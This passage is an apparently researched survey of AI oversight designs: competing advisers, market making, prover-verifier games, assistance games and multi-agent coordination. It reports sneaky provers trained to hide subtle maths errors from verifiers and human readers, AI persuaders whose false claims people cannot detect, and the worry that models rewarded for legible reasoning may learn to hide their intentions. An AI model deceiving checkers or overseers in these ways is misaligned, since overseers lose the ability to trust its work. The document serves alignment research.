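The experiment is weak evidence for Hubinger's proposal. It included no human judge, so the predictor reported its own belief instead of forecasting a judge's. The models followed prompts and did not learn from the game, so the experiment did not test the central idea that a trained predictor comes to anticipate the arguments. Some of the gain may come simply from letting a model reconsider its answer several times. The stopping rule is also loose, since it counts successive probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.64 as settled even though the answer has changed from no to yes.

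### One human and several biased advisers

Debaters and Hubinger's adversary earn points for their effect on a verdict or a forecast. Commercial AI systems might instead have goals about what their users do next. For example, a medical assistant whose sponsor makes drugs might give generally good advice but favour the sponsor's products. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when a person can do well with several such advisers, none of which shares the person's goals.

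Their condition is about averages. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the human of taking action *a* when the true state of the world is *y*, and let *U*<sub>1</sub> to *U*<sub>*k*</sub> be the corresponding values for the *k* advisers. There must be weights *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>*k*</sub>, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and state

|*w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub>(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*U*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

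These weighted averages make up the convex hull of the advisers' utilities, and the condition requires the human's utility to lie within ε of that hull, apart from the constant. If each drug company has its own biased assistant, the biases can cancel out in the average.

Each adviser first commits to a way of conversing, as a company does when it releases a model. The human sees how each one behaves, chooses the best way to talk to them, and then acts. In every Nash equilibrium among the advisers, the human's expected value is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide. For example, if values range from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, a human who would get 0.90 from the aligned adviser gets at least 0.80.

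The theorem also requires that the result be the same whichever adviser switches to the approach that is best for the human. This holds if a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the human to the best action, because the human would then take that action whichever adviser pointed to it.

### Two advisers with opposite biases

An example by Collina and colleagues shows how the guarantee arises. A judge hears from a prosecution AI and a defence AI, both of which know whether the defendant is guilty. The prosecution AI gains only from a conviction and the defence AI only from an acquittal, but each gains more from that verdict when it is correct.

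| Verdict | Judge | Prosecution AI | Defence AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicts a guilty defendant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convicts an innocent defendant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquits a guilty defendant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquits an innocent defendant | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In every row, the two AIs' values add up to the judge's, so their biases cancel exactly and ε is zero. (Using a sum instead of an average changes the scale but doesn't affect the result.) Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge acquits when the odds are even. The next table gives the average values for three ways the AIs might behave.

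| What the AIs disclose | Prosecution AI | Defence AI | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither discloses anything | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| The prosecution AI is silent; the defence AI calls every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones innocent | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Both disclose the whole truth | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

If neither AI discloses anything, the judge convicts everyone. The defence AI can do better with the partial disclosure in the second row. When this disclosure labels a defendant innocent, the odds of guilt are exactly even, so the judge acquits. The prosecution AI then gets only 0.67, but it can raise this to 1.33 by disclosing the whole truth. Once both disclose everything, neither can change the verdict by withholding something, because the judge still learns it from the other.

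The same reasoning covers every other combination. If the judge averages less than 2, the AIs' values also add up to less than 2, so at least one AI gets less than it would under full disclosure and would gain by telling the whole truth. Every equilibrium therefore gives the judge the full 2.

For this to work, the AIs have to respond to each other. If each behaves as though it were the judge's only adviser, the outcome is the one in the second row, and the judge averages 1.67 even after combining what both have said. The AIs also need different biases. If both favor the prosecution, both can stay silent and the judge convicts everyone, so neither has a reason to speak.

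Collina and colleagues extend the result in two ways. If the human tries out all the advisers and uses only the best one, the 2ε guarantee holds without any assumption about how much an aligned adviser could teach them. If the human reports their beliefs honestly but sometimes picks a slightly worse action, a similar guarantee holds with extra error terms, as long as the human's information largely overlaps with the advisers'.

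### Is the human's utility near the hull?

To test the condition, Collina and colleagues asked whether a weighted average of many AI systems' ratings matches a person's ratings better than the best single system does. In the first test, a language model rated films under 100 slightly different versions of a prompt, and its ratings were compared with real viewers' average ratings. The best weighted average had a mean squared error about 71 per cent lower than the best single version. The reduction was about 52 per cent in a test on 1,000 moral scenarios, but the target ratings there came from the same model under another prompt, not from a person. A third test compared nine language models' answers to opinion surveys with individual Americans' answers, and weighted combinations again matched the people more closely than any single model did.

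On the film ratings, an average with equal weights did worse than the best single version, so a person can't simply average the advice. The theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, not that anyone knows them. However, it limits the error for every action and state, whereas these tests measured the average squared error, so a combination that is close on most films could still be far off on an important one.

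In simulated markets with up to six advisers, the human's value never fell below the theoretical lower limit and usually exceeded it. Adding a second adviser often helped considerably. The simulations calculated the equilibria from tables of values, so they involved no actual persuasion. The simulated human also always drew the correct conclusion from what the advisers disclosed.

### The judge as the weak point

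Real people often fail to draw the correct conclusion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The AI systems shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

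Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did.

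Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, which is the most worrying finding for a design that relies on a human judge. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The AI's persuasive advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about a topic, but it was still clear.

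This undermines a step in the courtroom example. The prosecution AI could count on its 1.33 because the judge would recognise the truth once either side disclosed it. If the judge believes whoever makes more claims, the prosecution AI can get everyone convicted by inventing many claims, and average 1.67. The defence AI then gains nothing by telling the truth, and full disclosure is no longer the only stable outcome.

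The experiments are weaker evidence against debate, because each participant heard only one persuader. An opponent in a debate could have exposed the false claims, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether that would have helped. Debate also limits both sides to short statements, which removes much of the advantage of saying more. Market making has no such limit unless the designer adds one, and it rewards the adversary for whatever text moves the forecast most.

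Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. But a judge who decides at the end of the exchange does so when the influence is strongest. Waiting months would rarely be practical, and the judge might forget the good arguments along with the bad ones.

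## Designs in which one AI makes its answers checkable by another and by a human

Advisers who compete for a judge's verdict may still give arguments that the judge cannot follow. A designer can tackle this problem directly by training an AI to write answers that a weaker reader can check for mistakes. In the imitation game, by contrast, the overseer accommodates the AI.

### Prover and verifier

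In a prover-verifier game, the prover is a powerful AI that might mislead, and the verifier is a weaker AI that the designer trusts. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier scores by answering correctly, and the prover scores whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. They therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no.

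Suppose the verifier must decide whether 8,633 is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and it can multiply but cannot search for factors. The prover sends 89 and 97, and the verifier multiplies them and answers yes. If the number were 8,641, no pair of smaller whole numbers would pass this check, because 8,641 is prime.

A good way of checking has two properties:

- Completeness: when the true answer is yes, some prover can convince the verifier.
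- Soundness: when the true answer is no, no prover can convince the verifier.

### Why the verifier should commit first

Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players receive the question. If the verifier receives the question before it chooses a strategy, it can choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right, and never learn to check anything. The verifier therefore has to choose its strategy before it receives the question, which leaves three cases.

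If the prover commits to a strategy first, it does best by withholding information. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose half the numbers are prime. If the prover commits to sending true factors whenever they exist, the verifier might learn to give "yes" a probability of 99 per cent for products and 1 per cent for primes, and the prover's average loss is 2.31. The loss falls to 0.69 if the prover sends the same useless message every time, because the verifier can then do no better than give "yes" a probability of 50 per cent.

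If the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, checking the answer with factors is a Nash equilibrium, but there are also bad equilibria. In one, the verifier ignores the prover and the prover sends nonsense, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

If the verifier moves first, it can commit to the rule "answer yes only if the prover's two numbers multiply to the number in the question". The prover's best reply is then to find the factors. Anil and colleagues prove that, when the verifier moves first, the players are at equilibrium exactly when their way of checking is complete and sound. The designer therefore wants a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader.

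This proof relies on restrictions, such as a prover that never randomises. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that without them, a verifier-first equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. They add that a single message from the prover limits the game to problems in NP, the class in which Shah placed market making. They propose letting the verifier ask questions over several rounds, which in theory extends the game to PSPACE, as in ideal debate.

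Working out how the prover would respond to every change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. Anil and colleagues instead trained two small networks in alternation, then froze the verifier and continued to train the prover against it. If the verifier's rule is a good first move, this extra training should not help the prover.

In one test, each image was a 10 × 10 grid containing a plus sign, and the verifier had to identify its colour. The verifier could look at only part of the grid, and the prover told it where to look. The frozen verifier rejected almost all false claims. A second verifier, trained with a fully cooperative prover, accepted every false claim because checking had never been useful during its training.

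### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They call an answer legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. The prover and verifier both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, but the prover's initial training used about a thousand times as much computing power. The prover had to solve grade-school math word problems and show its working.

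A single prover plays one of two roles, set by its prompt. As the helpful prover, it tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and as the sneaky prover, it tries to do so with incorrect ones. Training proceeds in rounds.

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The verifier stays fixed while the prover practises both roles against it.
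3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. The prover's solutions join the verifier's examples for the next round, and both networks restart from their original state.

The verifier stays fixed while the prover responds, so each round mimics a game in which the verifier moves first. The growing pool of examples also stops the prover from reusing old tricks, just as training the evaluator against every past strategy does in the imitation game.

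The prover's reward depends on how the verifier scores a solution relative to other attempts at the same problem. The table shows the rule applied to four invented solutions.

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to the average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but plausible | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct but hard to follow | −1 | −1 | −1 |
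| Obviously wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing earns the helpful prover no more than an obviously wrong one. A reward that put correctness first worked worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles under that reward, so the verifier could identify the author without checking the mathematics. A small network they trained to tell the two provers apart succeeded throughout training under that reward, but did little better than chance by the last round under the reward in the table.

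The results also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the two were equal in size, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings were the cause.

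A simpler reason may be that the training counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, so a verifier that can solve the problem itself can ignore the working. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier-first equilibrium of their game is complete and sound if the prover can use any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. But a verifier that solves every problem correctly also satisfies both properties, even if it accepts solutions that no person could follow. The game therefore encourages readable working only if the verifier can't judge the answer without it.

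### What human readers could catch

The verifier stands in for a person, so Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could check the solutions too. In the main study, 75 paid readers made 15,983 judgements. They had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each reader saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers excluded four readers who did no better than chance.

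The comparison prover was trained only to get the right answer. As it improved, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Kirchner and colleagues plot the readers' accuracy but don't state percentages.

| Solutions from | Change in readers' accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prover trained only for correctness | Fell during training | Main study |
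| Helpful prover | Rose over the rounds, and ended level with the original prover | Main study |
| Sneaky prover | Began fairly high and fell over the rounds | Pilot study with 10 readers |

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model optimized only for correct answers as when judging less optimized solutions. In later rounds of the game, people needed less time to correctly judge solutions from the helpful prover, the model trained to write correct solutions that a smaller verifier model accepts.

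The sneaky prover's mistakes were often obvious at first but became easier to miss. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of rooms. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to four gallons instead of three. The other steps follow correctly from this error, giving each flatmate a share of $100 instead of $75. A reader with 45 seconds and no calculator could easily miss the division error.

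The evidence that these solutions fooled people more often is weak. The pilot's readers had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain why their accuracy fell. The result for helpful solutions is much stronger, but the incorrect solutions in that test were the helpful prover's own mistakes. The test shows that the training made honest mistakes easier to catch, but it doesn't show that readers can resist an AI that wants to fool them.

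The training also creates an AI that is good at deception. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with different prompts, so a designer who releases the helpful prover also releases a model that can write subtle errors. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using this ability to produce flawed solutions for training AI critics.

### The accuracy lost

A prover trained in this way solves fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. According to OpenAI, training with the game improved accuracy by half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of about 60 per cent with the game and about 80 per cent with training for correctness alone.

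One likely cause is that the prover's written steps must both help it solve the problem and make the solution clear to others. A language model may do better with notes that nobody else could follow, and if the designer rewards clear notes, it loses some useful ways of thinking. Sharing a network with the sneaky prover may also hurt, since the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

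Kirchner and colleagues proposed having one model solve the problem by any method and a second model write the explanation. They saw another advantage in this separation, because rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks might teach it to hide its intentions.

### A solver and a translator

In this version, Kim and Lee first train a solver only for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites the solver's work for the verifier in one of two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's final answer, right or wrong, and make it convincing. The sneaky translator has the true answer and writes a convincing case for a different one. The verifier's task is still to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

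Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness. The earlier game required the prover to answer every problem correctly. Their game only requires the verifier to accept every translation whose answer is correct, so the solver may make mistakes without breaking the guarantee. They prove that the players are at a verifier-first equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the checking is complete and sound.

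When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer, and in the theorem it still gains by making that answer convincing. The guarantee then depends entirely on the verifier rejecting the answer. The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, which is a strong assumption about a model chosen because it is weaker than the solver. In training, Kim and Lee reduced the incentive to mislead. When the solver was wrong, a faithful translation with an above-average score received less reward the more convincing it was.

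The solver and the translator were both Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer, and therefore its accuracy, 99.8 per cent of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. This follows fairly directly from the design. The ordinary game did much worse than in the 2024 experiment, but Kim and Lee used different models and changed parts of the method. They also acknowledge that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof. The gap between 22.3 and 56.9 per cent may therefore exaggerate the benefit of a separate translator.

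A larger uncertainty is whether the translations are easier for people to check, because Kim and Lee did no human experiments. They observe that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples suggests that this may not make them easier to check. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation works out 42 and 126, then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation has the same two steps but states the answer as 126, so a person can tell which is right only by doing the addition.

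The 2024 experiment still seems to be the only one in which people checked the work of provers trained in this way. More recent evidence on legibility comes from AI readers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on problems in mathematics, science and logic. They gave small models progressively longer portions of this reasoning and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer.

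The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for how helpful its reasoning was. Across the models, accuracy and helpfulness had a weak negative correlation of −0.39, which hardly changed when the researchers controlled for length. But Kimi-K2-Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and the most helpful reasoning, so a capable model can also be easy to follow. Roytburg and colleagues also found some evidence that helpful reasoning is easier for weak models to verify in mathematics and logic, but less so where the answer depends on facts.

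### How this differs from the imitation game

| | Imitation game | Prover-verifier game |
|---|---|---|
| Who adapts to the weaker party | The overseer, who works in a way the imitator can copy | The prover, which writes in a way the verifier can check |
| What the second AI measures | Who produced the work | Whether the answer is correct |
| What the human must be able to do | Do the task acceptably in a way the AI can learn | Follow a finished solution and notice a flaw |

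In both designs, the more capable party gives something up. The overseer in the video game gives up the star and 100 points, while the prover gives up some correct answers. An AI can practise on millions of problems, so it is usually easier to make the AI adapt than the person. However, the prover adapts to a small AI rather than to the person. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that the benefit carried over to human readers, and it may not do so on harder problems, since a small model and a person may overlook different mistakes.

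The second AI's task determines what the designer needs for training. Training an evaluator requires only labels showing who produced each piece of work, since the overseer's work supplies the standard, whereas training a verifier requires labels showing which answers are correct. Such labels are available for grade-school mathematics, but not for writing a leaflet about a vaccine, which has no single correct text. The designer could train the verifier on problems with known answers and hope that clear explanation carries over to other tasks. Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of problems, so they couldn't test this.

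The prover-verifier game requires less skill from the human than imitation does. Someone who cannot factor 8,633 can still multiply 89 by 97 to check the answer, so the prover can go beyond what a person could demonstrate. But the answer must come with a short argument that the person can check, and some judgements have none. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can hardly justify in words. An imitator could still learn that task from a person who does it.

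## Two AI assistants with nearly the human's goals

Debaters and sneaky provers gain when someone else loses, so the designer has to arrange the contest carefully for the human to benefit. Two AI systems that both wanted what the human wants would need no contest, but they would still have to find out what that is and work together.

### A payoff that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game for one human and one robot, now also called an "assistance game". Both act in the same environment and receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on a quantity θ, which describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values and has to learn the rest from what the human does.

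The robot always maximises the human's reward, so its aim never changes. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should conclude that this person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. It also has no reason to copy the human. If the robot can do something better than the human, doing it the robot's way earns a higher shared reward.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

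Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, and the robot would infer a strong preference for staples.

| Human makes | Reward | Robot then makes | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human loses 0.02 on their own turn but gains 4.10 on the robot's. Making two staples yields a total of 92 × (1 − θ), while making one of each yields 51 whatever θ is. The human should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

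This resembles accommodation, except that this human looks for something informative, while the overseer in the imitation game looks for something the imitator can reproduce. The robot then makes 50 of each, which the human could not have demonstrated.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A simulated expert went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A simulated teacher visited other good areas too, and the robot then performed better by every measure. The robot performed best when it assumed the human acted fairly well but not perfectly. If it expected perfect behaviour, many different goals would have produced the same path, so the teacher couldn't show the robot which goal was right.

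### Two assistants who agree on everything

The original game and *AssistanceZero* (2025) both have one robot. *AssistanceZero* extends the method from around ten possible goals to about 10<sup>400</sup>. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) adds humans rather than robots, and those humans may have reason to mislead the robot about their preferences.

Adding a second assistant creates a different difficulty. Suppose the human sells boxed sets that need both paperclips and staples. Two assistants each run one machine, and Assistant A's is better suited to paperclips. Each cell of the payoff table gives an invented payoff that the human and both assistants each receive.

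| | B makes paperclips | B makes staples |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes paperclips** | 0 | 3 |
| **A makes staples** | 2 | 0 |

As in the earlier table of prose and lists, both ways of coordinating are equilibria, including the one worth only 2. A mixed equilibrium, in which A makes paperclips 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, yields just 1.2.

The assistants can do even worse if they learned their habits separately. If each trained with a partner that always made staples, both will make paperclips when they first meet, and the payoff is 0 even though both know exactly what the human wants. It doesn't help for the human to demonstrate by making one of each, because this shows that the sets need both products but not which assistant should make which.

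The human could settle this choice by telling A to make the paperclips, but only after noticing it, and two assistants may face thousands of such choices a day.

In theory, a designer could avoid the problem by computing a joint plan in advance. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes solving an assistance game as finding a strategy for the whole team. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, with one robot, an optimal plan needs to track only the state of the world and the robot's current beliefs about θ. If two assistants started with the same beliefs and saw the same things, a planner could treat them as one robot with two bodies. But the calculation assumes that the designer can program the human too, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible. They also left the choice between equally good plans to later work.

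Even a human and a single assistant can misread each other. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a human who is still learning which option is best and uses their actions as a code to tell the robot what they have found. The pair can learn as fast as possible this way, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes the actions by a different rule, so a human with two assistants needs a code that suits both.

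A human and an assistant who learn together do better if they first agree on how the human's actions translate into policies for the assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) measures how far their total reward falls short of about 63 per cent of what the best fixed joint plan would have earned. Over *T* rounds, this shortfall grows roughly as *T*<sup>3/4</sup> without prior agreement and roughly as the square root of *T* with it. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is 1,000 without agreement and 100 with it.

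### Conitzer's example: almost aligned and terrible for everyone

In the paperclip game, the assistants could reach a good equilibrium. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, constructed a case in which two agents have almost the human's goals but no good equilibrium exists. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) presents it as follows.

Two AI agents each provide one part of a service and choose its quality, a whole number from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so the overall quality *q* is the lower of the two numbers. Humanity's payoff is *q*. Each agent's payoff is also *q*, plus a bonus of 4 if its part has the lower quality or 2 if both parts have the same quality.

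The table shows one agent's payoff. The other agent's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| Own quality | Other: 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **6** | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **5** | 9 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
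| **1** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **0** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If both agents choose 7, humanity gets 7 and each agent gets 9. But either agent can get 10 by dropping to 6, because it loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus. The other agent now gets 6 and does best by dropping to 5, which gives it 9. The first agent then does best by dropping to 4. In every column of the table except the last, the highest payoff comes from choosing one level below the other agent. In the last column it comes from choosing 0, so both agents end at 0. Humanity gets nothing, and each agent gets 2 instead of 9.

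Randomising doesn't rescue them. Take the highest quality that either agent ever chooses at a supposed equilibrium, and suppose it is above 0.

- If the other agent never goes that high, the first agent can replace this choice with the other's highest one. It gains 2 whenever they now match and loses nothing otherwise.
- If the other agent sometimes goes equally high, the first agent can go one level lower. It gains 1 when the other chooses the top level, gains 2 when the other is one level below, and loses nothing otherwise.

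Either way, an agent would want to change, so the highest quality at equilibrium must be 0.

Game theorists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms that consider only the learner's own payoff to reach the bad equilibrium. In *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2024) predicts the same for standard reinforcement learning.

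The bonus can be much smaller relative to the scale than 4 out of 7, which may seem too large for agents that are "almost" aligned. An agent gains by undercutting whenever half the bonus exceeds one step in quality, so a finer scale allows a smaller bonus. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* uses a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, with a bonus of 22. On a scale from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 1, a bonus of 3 is enough. But the agents would then gain only 0.5 by undercutting a matching offer by one step, and a slow or noisy learner might take a long time to move down the scale.

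If the bonus is too small relative to the steps, every pair of equal qualities is an equilibrium. The agents can then stay at 7, but they can also get stuck at 0.

### Ways back up the table

The human could become a player in this game by committing to a rule. Suppose, for example, that the human can inspect both parts and always discards a service whose parts differ in quality, so that *q* counts as 0. An agent that drops from 7 to 6 then gets only its bonus of 4, compared with 9 for staying at 7. Both agents choosing 7 is now an equilibrium, but so is matching at 0 or at any level from 2 to 6, so the agents again face the coordination problem. The human also has to discard a service of quality 6 if the rule calls for it, and would be tempted to keep it.

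Repeating the game is the best-known remedy. Suppose both agents choose 7 until one chooses a lower number, after which both always choose 0. An agent that undercuts gets 10 once and then 2 per round, instead of 9 per round. Staying at 7 is better if the agent values each round at least one eighth as much as the round before.

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that repeated games have so many equilibria that the agents may not agree on one, and that a small change in conditions can turn full cooperation into none. Repetition also helps only if the agents care about future rounds, but the imitator in meeting halfway and the adversary in market making are supposed to care only about the current one.

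Agents that can read each other's code can also cooperate by making their choices depend on that code. In a prisoner's dilemma, a program can cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither gains by switching to a different one. But if the two programs differ by even one character, both defect. A more robust program cooperates 1 per cent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice.

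These techniques would be undesirable in a debate. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that some safety proposals depend on competition, and that researchers could study the same methods to prevent cooperation. A designer who wants assistants to cooperate on quality but compete in checking each other's work has to keep those tasks separate.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a way to identify which part of such an arrangement went wrong. In a delegation game, several humans each leave their decisions to their own AI agent, and the agents then play a game with one another.

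In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or a beach road. A car scores 6 for the motorway or 2 for the beach road, minus a penalty if both take the same route.

| | Car 2: motorway | Car 2: beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1: beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

A failure of control occurs when a car doesn't serve its own passenger, for instance by taking the motorway when the passenger would enjoy the coast. A failure of cooperation occurs when the cars serve their passengers but get in each other's way. Here each car prefers the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and average 3. If one took the beach road, they would average 4.

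Each kind of failure can come from what the agents want or from how well they pursue it, which gives four measures, each from 0 to 1.

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | How closely an agent's preferences match its human's | How much of the payoff within its reach an agent obtains, given what the others do |
| **Cooperation** | How closely the agents' preferences match one another's | How far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards their best joint outcome |

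If a car gets 5 when it could get between 2 and 6, its individual capability is 0.75. If two fully capable cars split up, their collective capability is 1, because their average has risen all the way from 3 to 4.

Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the humans' average payoff falls below the best achievable. The limit is the sum of these parts:

- a term that shrinks as each agent's preferences approach its human's
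- the loss from the agents' individual mistakes
- the gap between the agents' worst equilibrium and their best outcome, multiplied by one minus their collective capability
- a remainder that arises if the agents differ from one another and their payoffs give the humans the wrong relative weights.

The case of one human with several agents is left to future work, but it can be handled by treating the human as two people with identical preferences. In the paperclip game, both assistants share the human's payoff. If neither makes individual mistakes, the only remaining source of loss is poor coordination, which can lower the payoff by up to 1.8, from 3 in the best outcome to 1.2 in the worst equilibrium.

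When both assistants make paperclips, each gets 0 but could have got more by switching. The measure therefore assigns both an individual capability of 0, even though each would have done well with the partner it trained with. In practice, this makes it hard to tell whether an assistant is incompetent or badly matched with its partner.

We can also use the measure of individual alignment to check how close the goals of Conitzer's agents are to the human's. The table shows a new calculation that uses the same settings as Sourbut and colleagues' experiments. Identical preferences score 1, opposite ones score 0, and unrelated ones score about 0.29.

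| Quality scale | Bonus for the lower part | Each agent's alignment with the human | Quality at the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 4 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0 to 100, steps of 10 | 22 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0 to 1,000, steps of 1 | 3 | 0.997 | 0 |

The smallest version is therefore not a very good example of near-perfect alignment, but the conclusion still holds when the alignment is close to perfect.

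Sourbut and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that each serve a different human. Even if every agent has exactly its own human's preferences and never makes a mistake, the only equilibrium can leave the humans with almost none of what they could have gained. This can happen even when the agents' preferences are almost identical. Aligning each AI separately or making each one more capable therefore does not guarantee a good joint outcome.

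The experiments used randomly generated games, with no people or trained AI systems. They varied one measure at a time and kept the others at 0.9, using 25 games with about ten outcomes each at every step. The humans' average payoff rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the paper attributes to the ease of coordinating in such small games. The trend held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, but the theoretical limits became looser.

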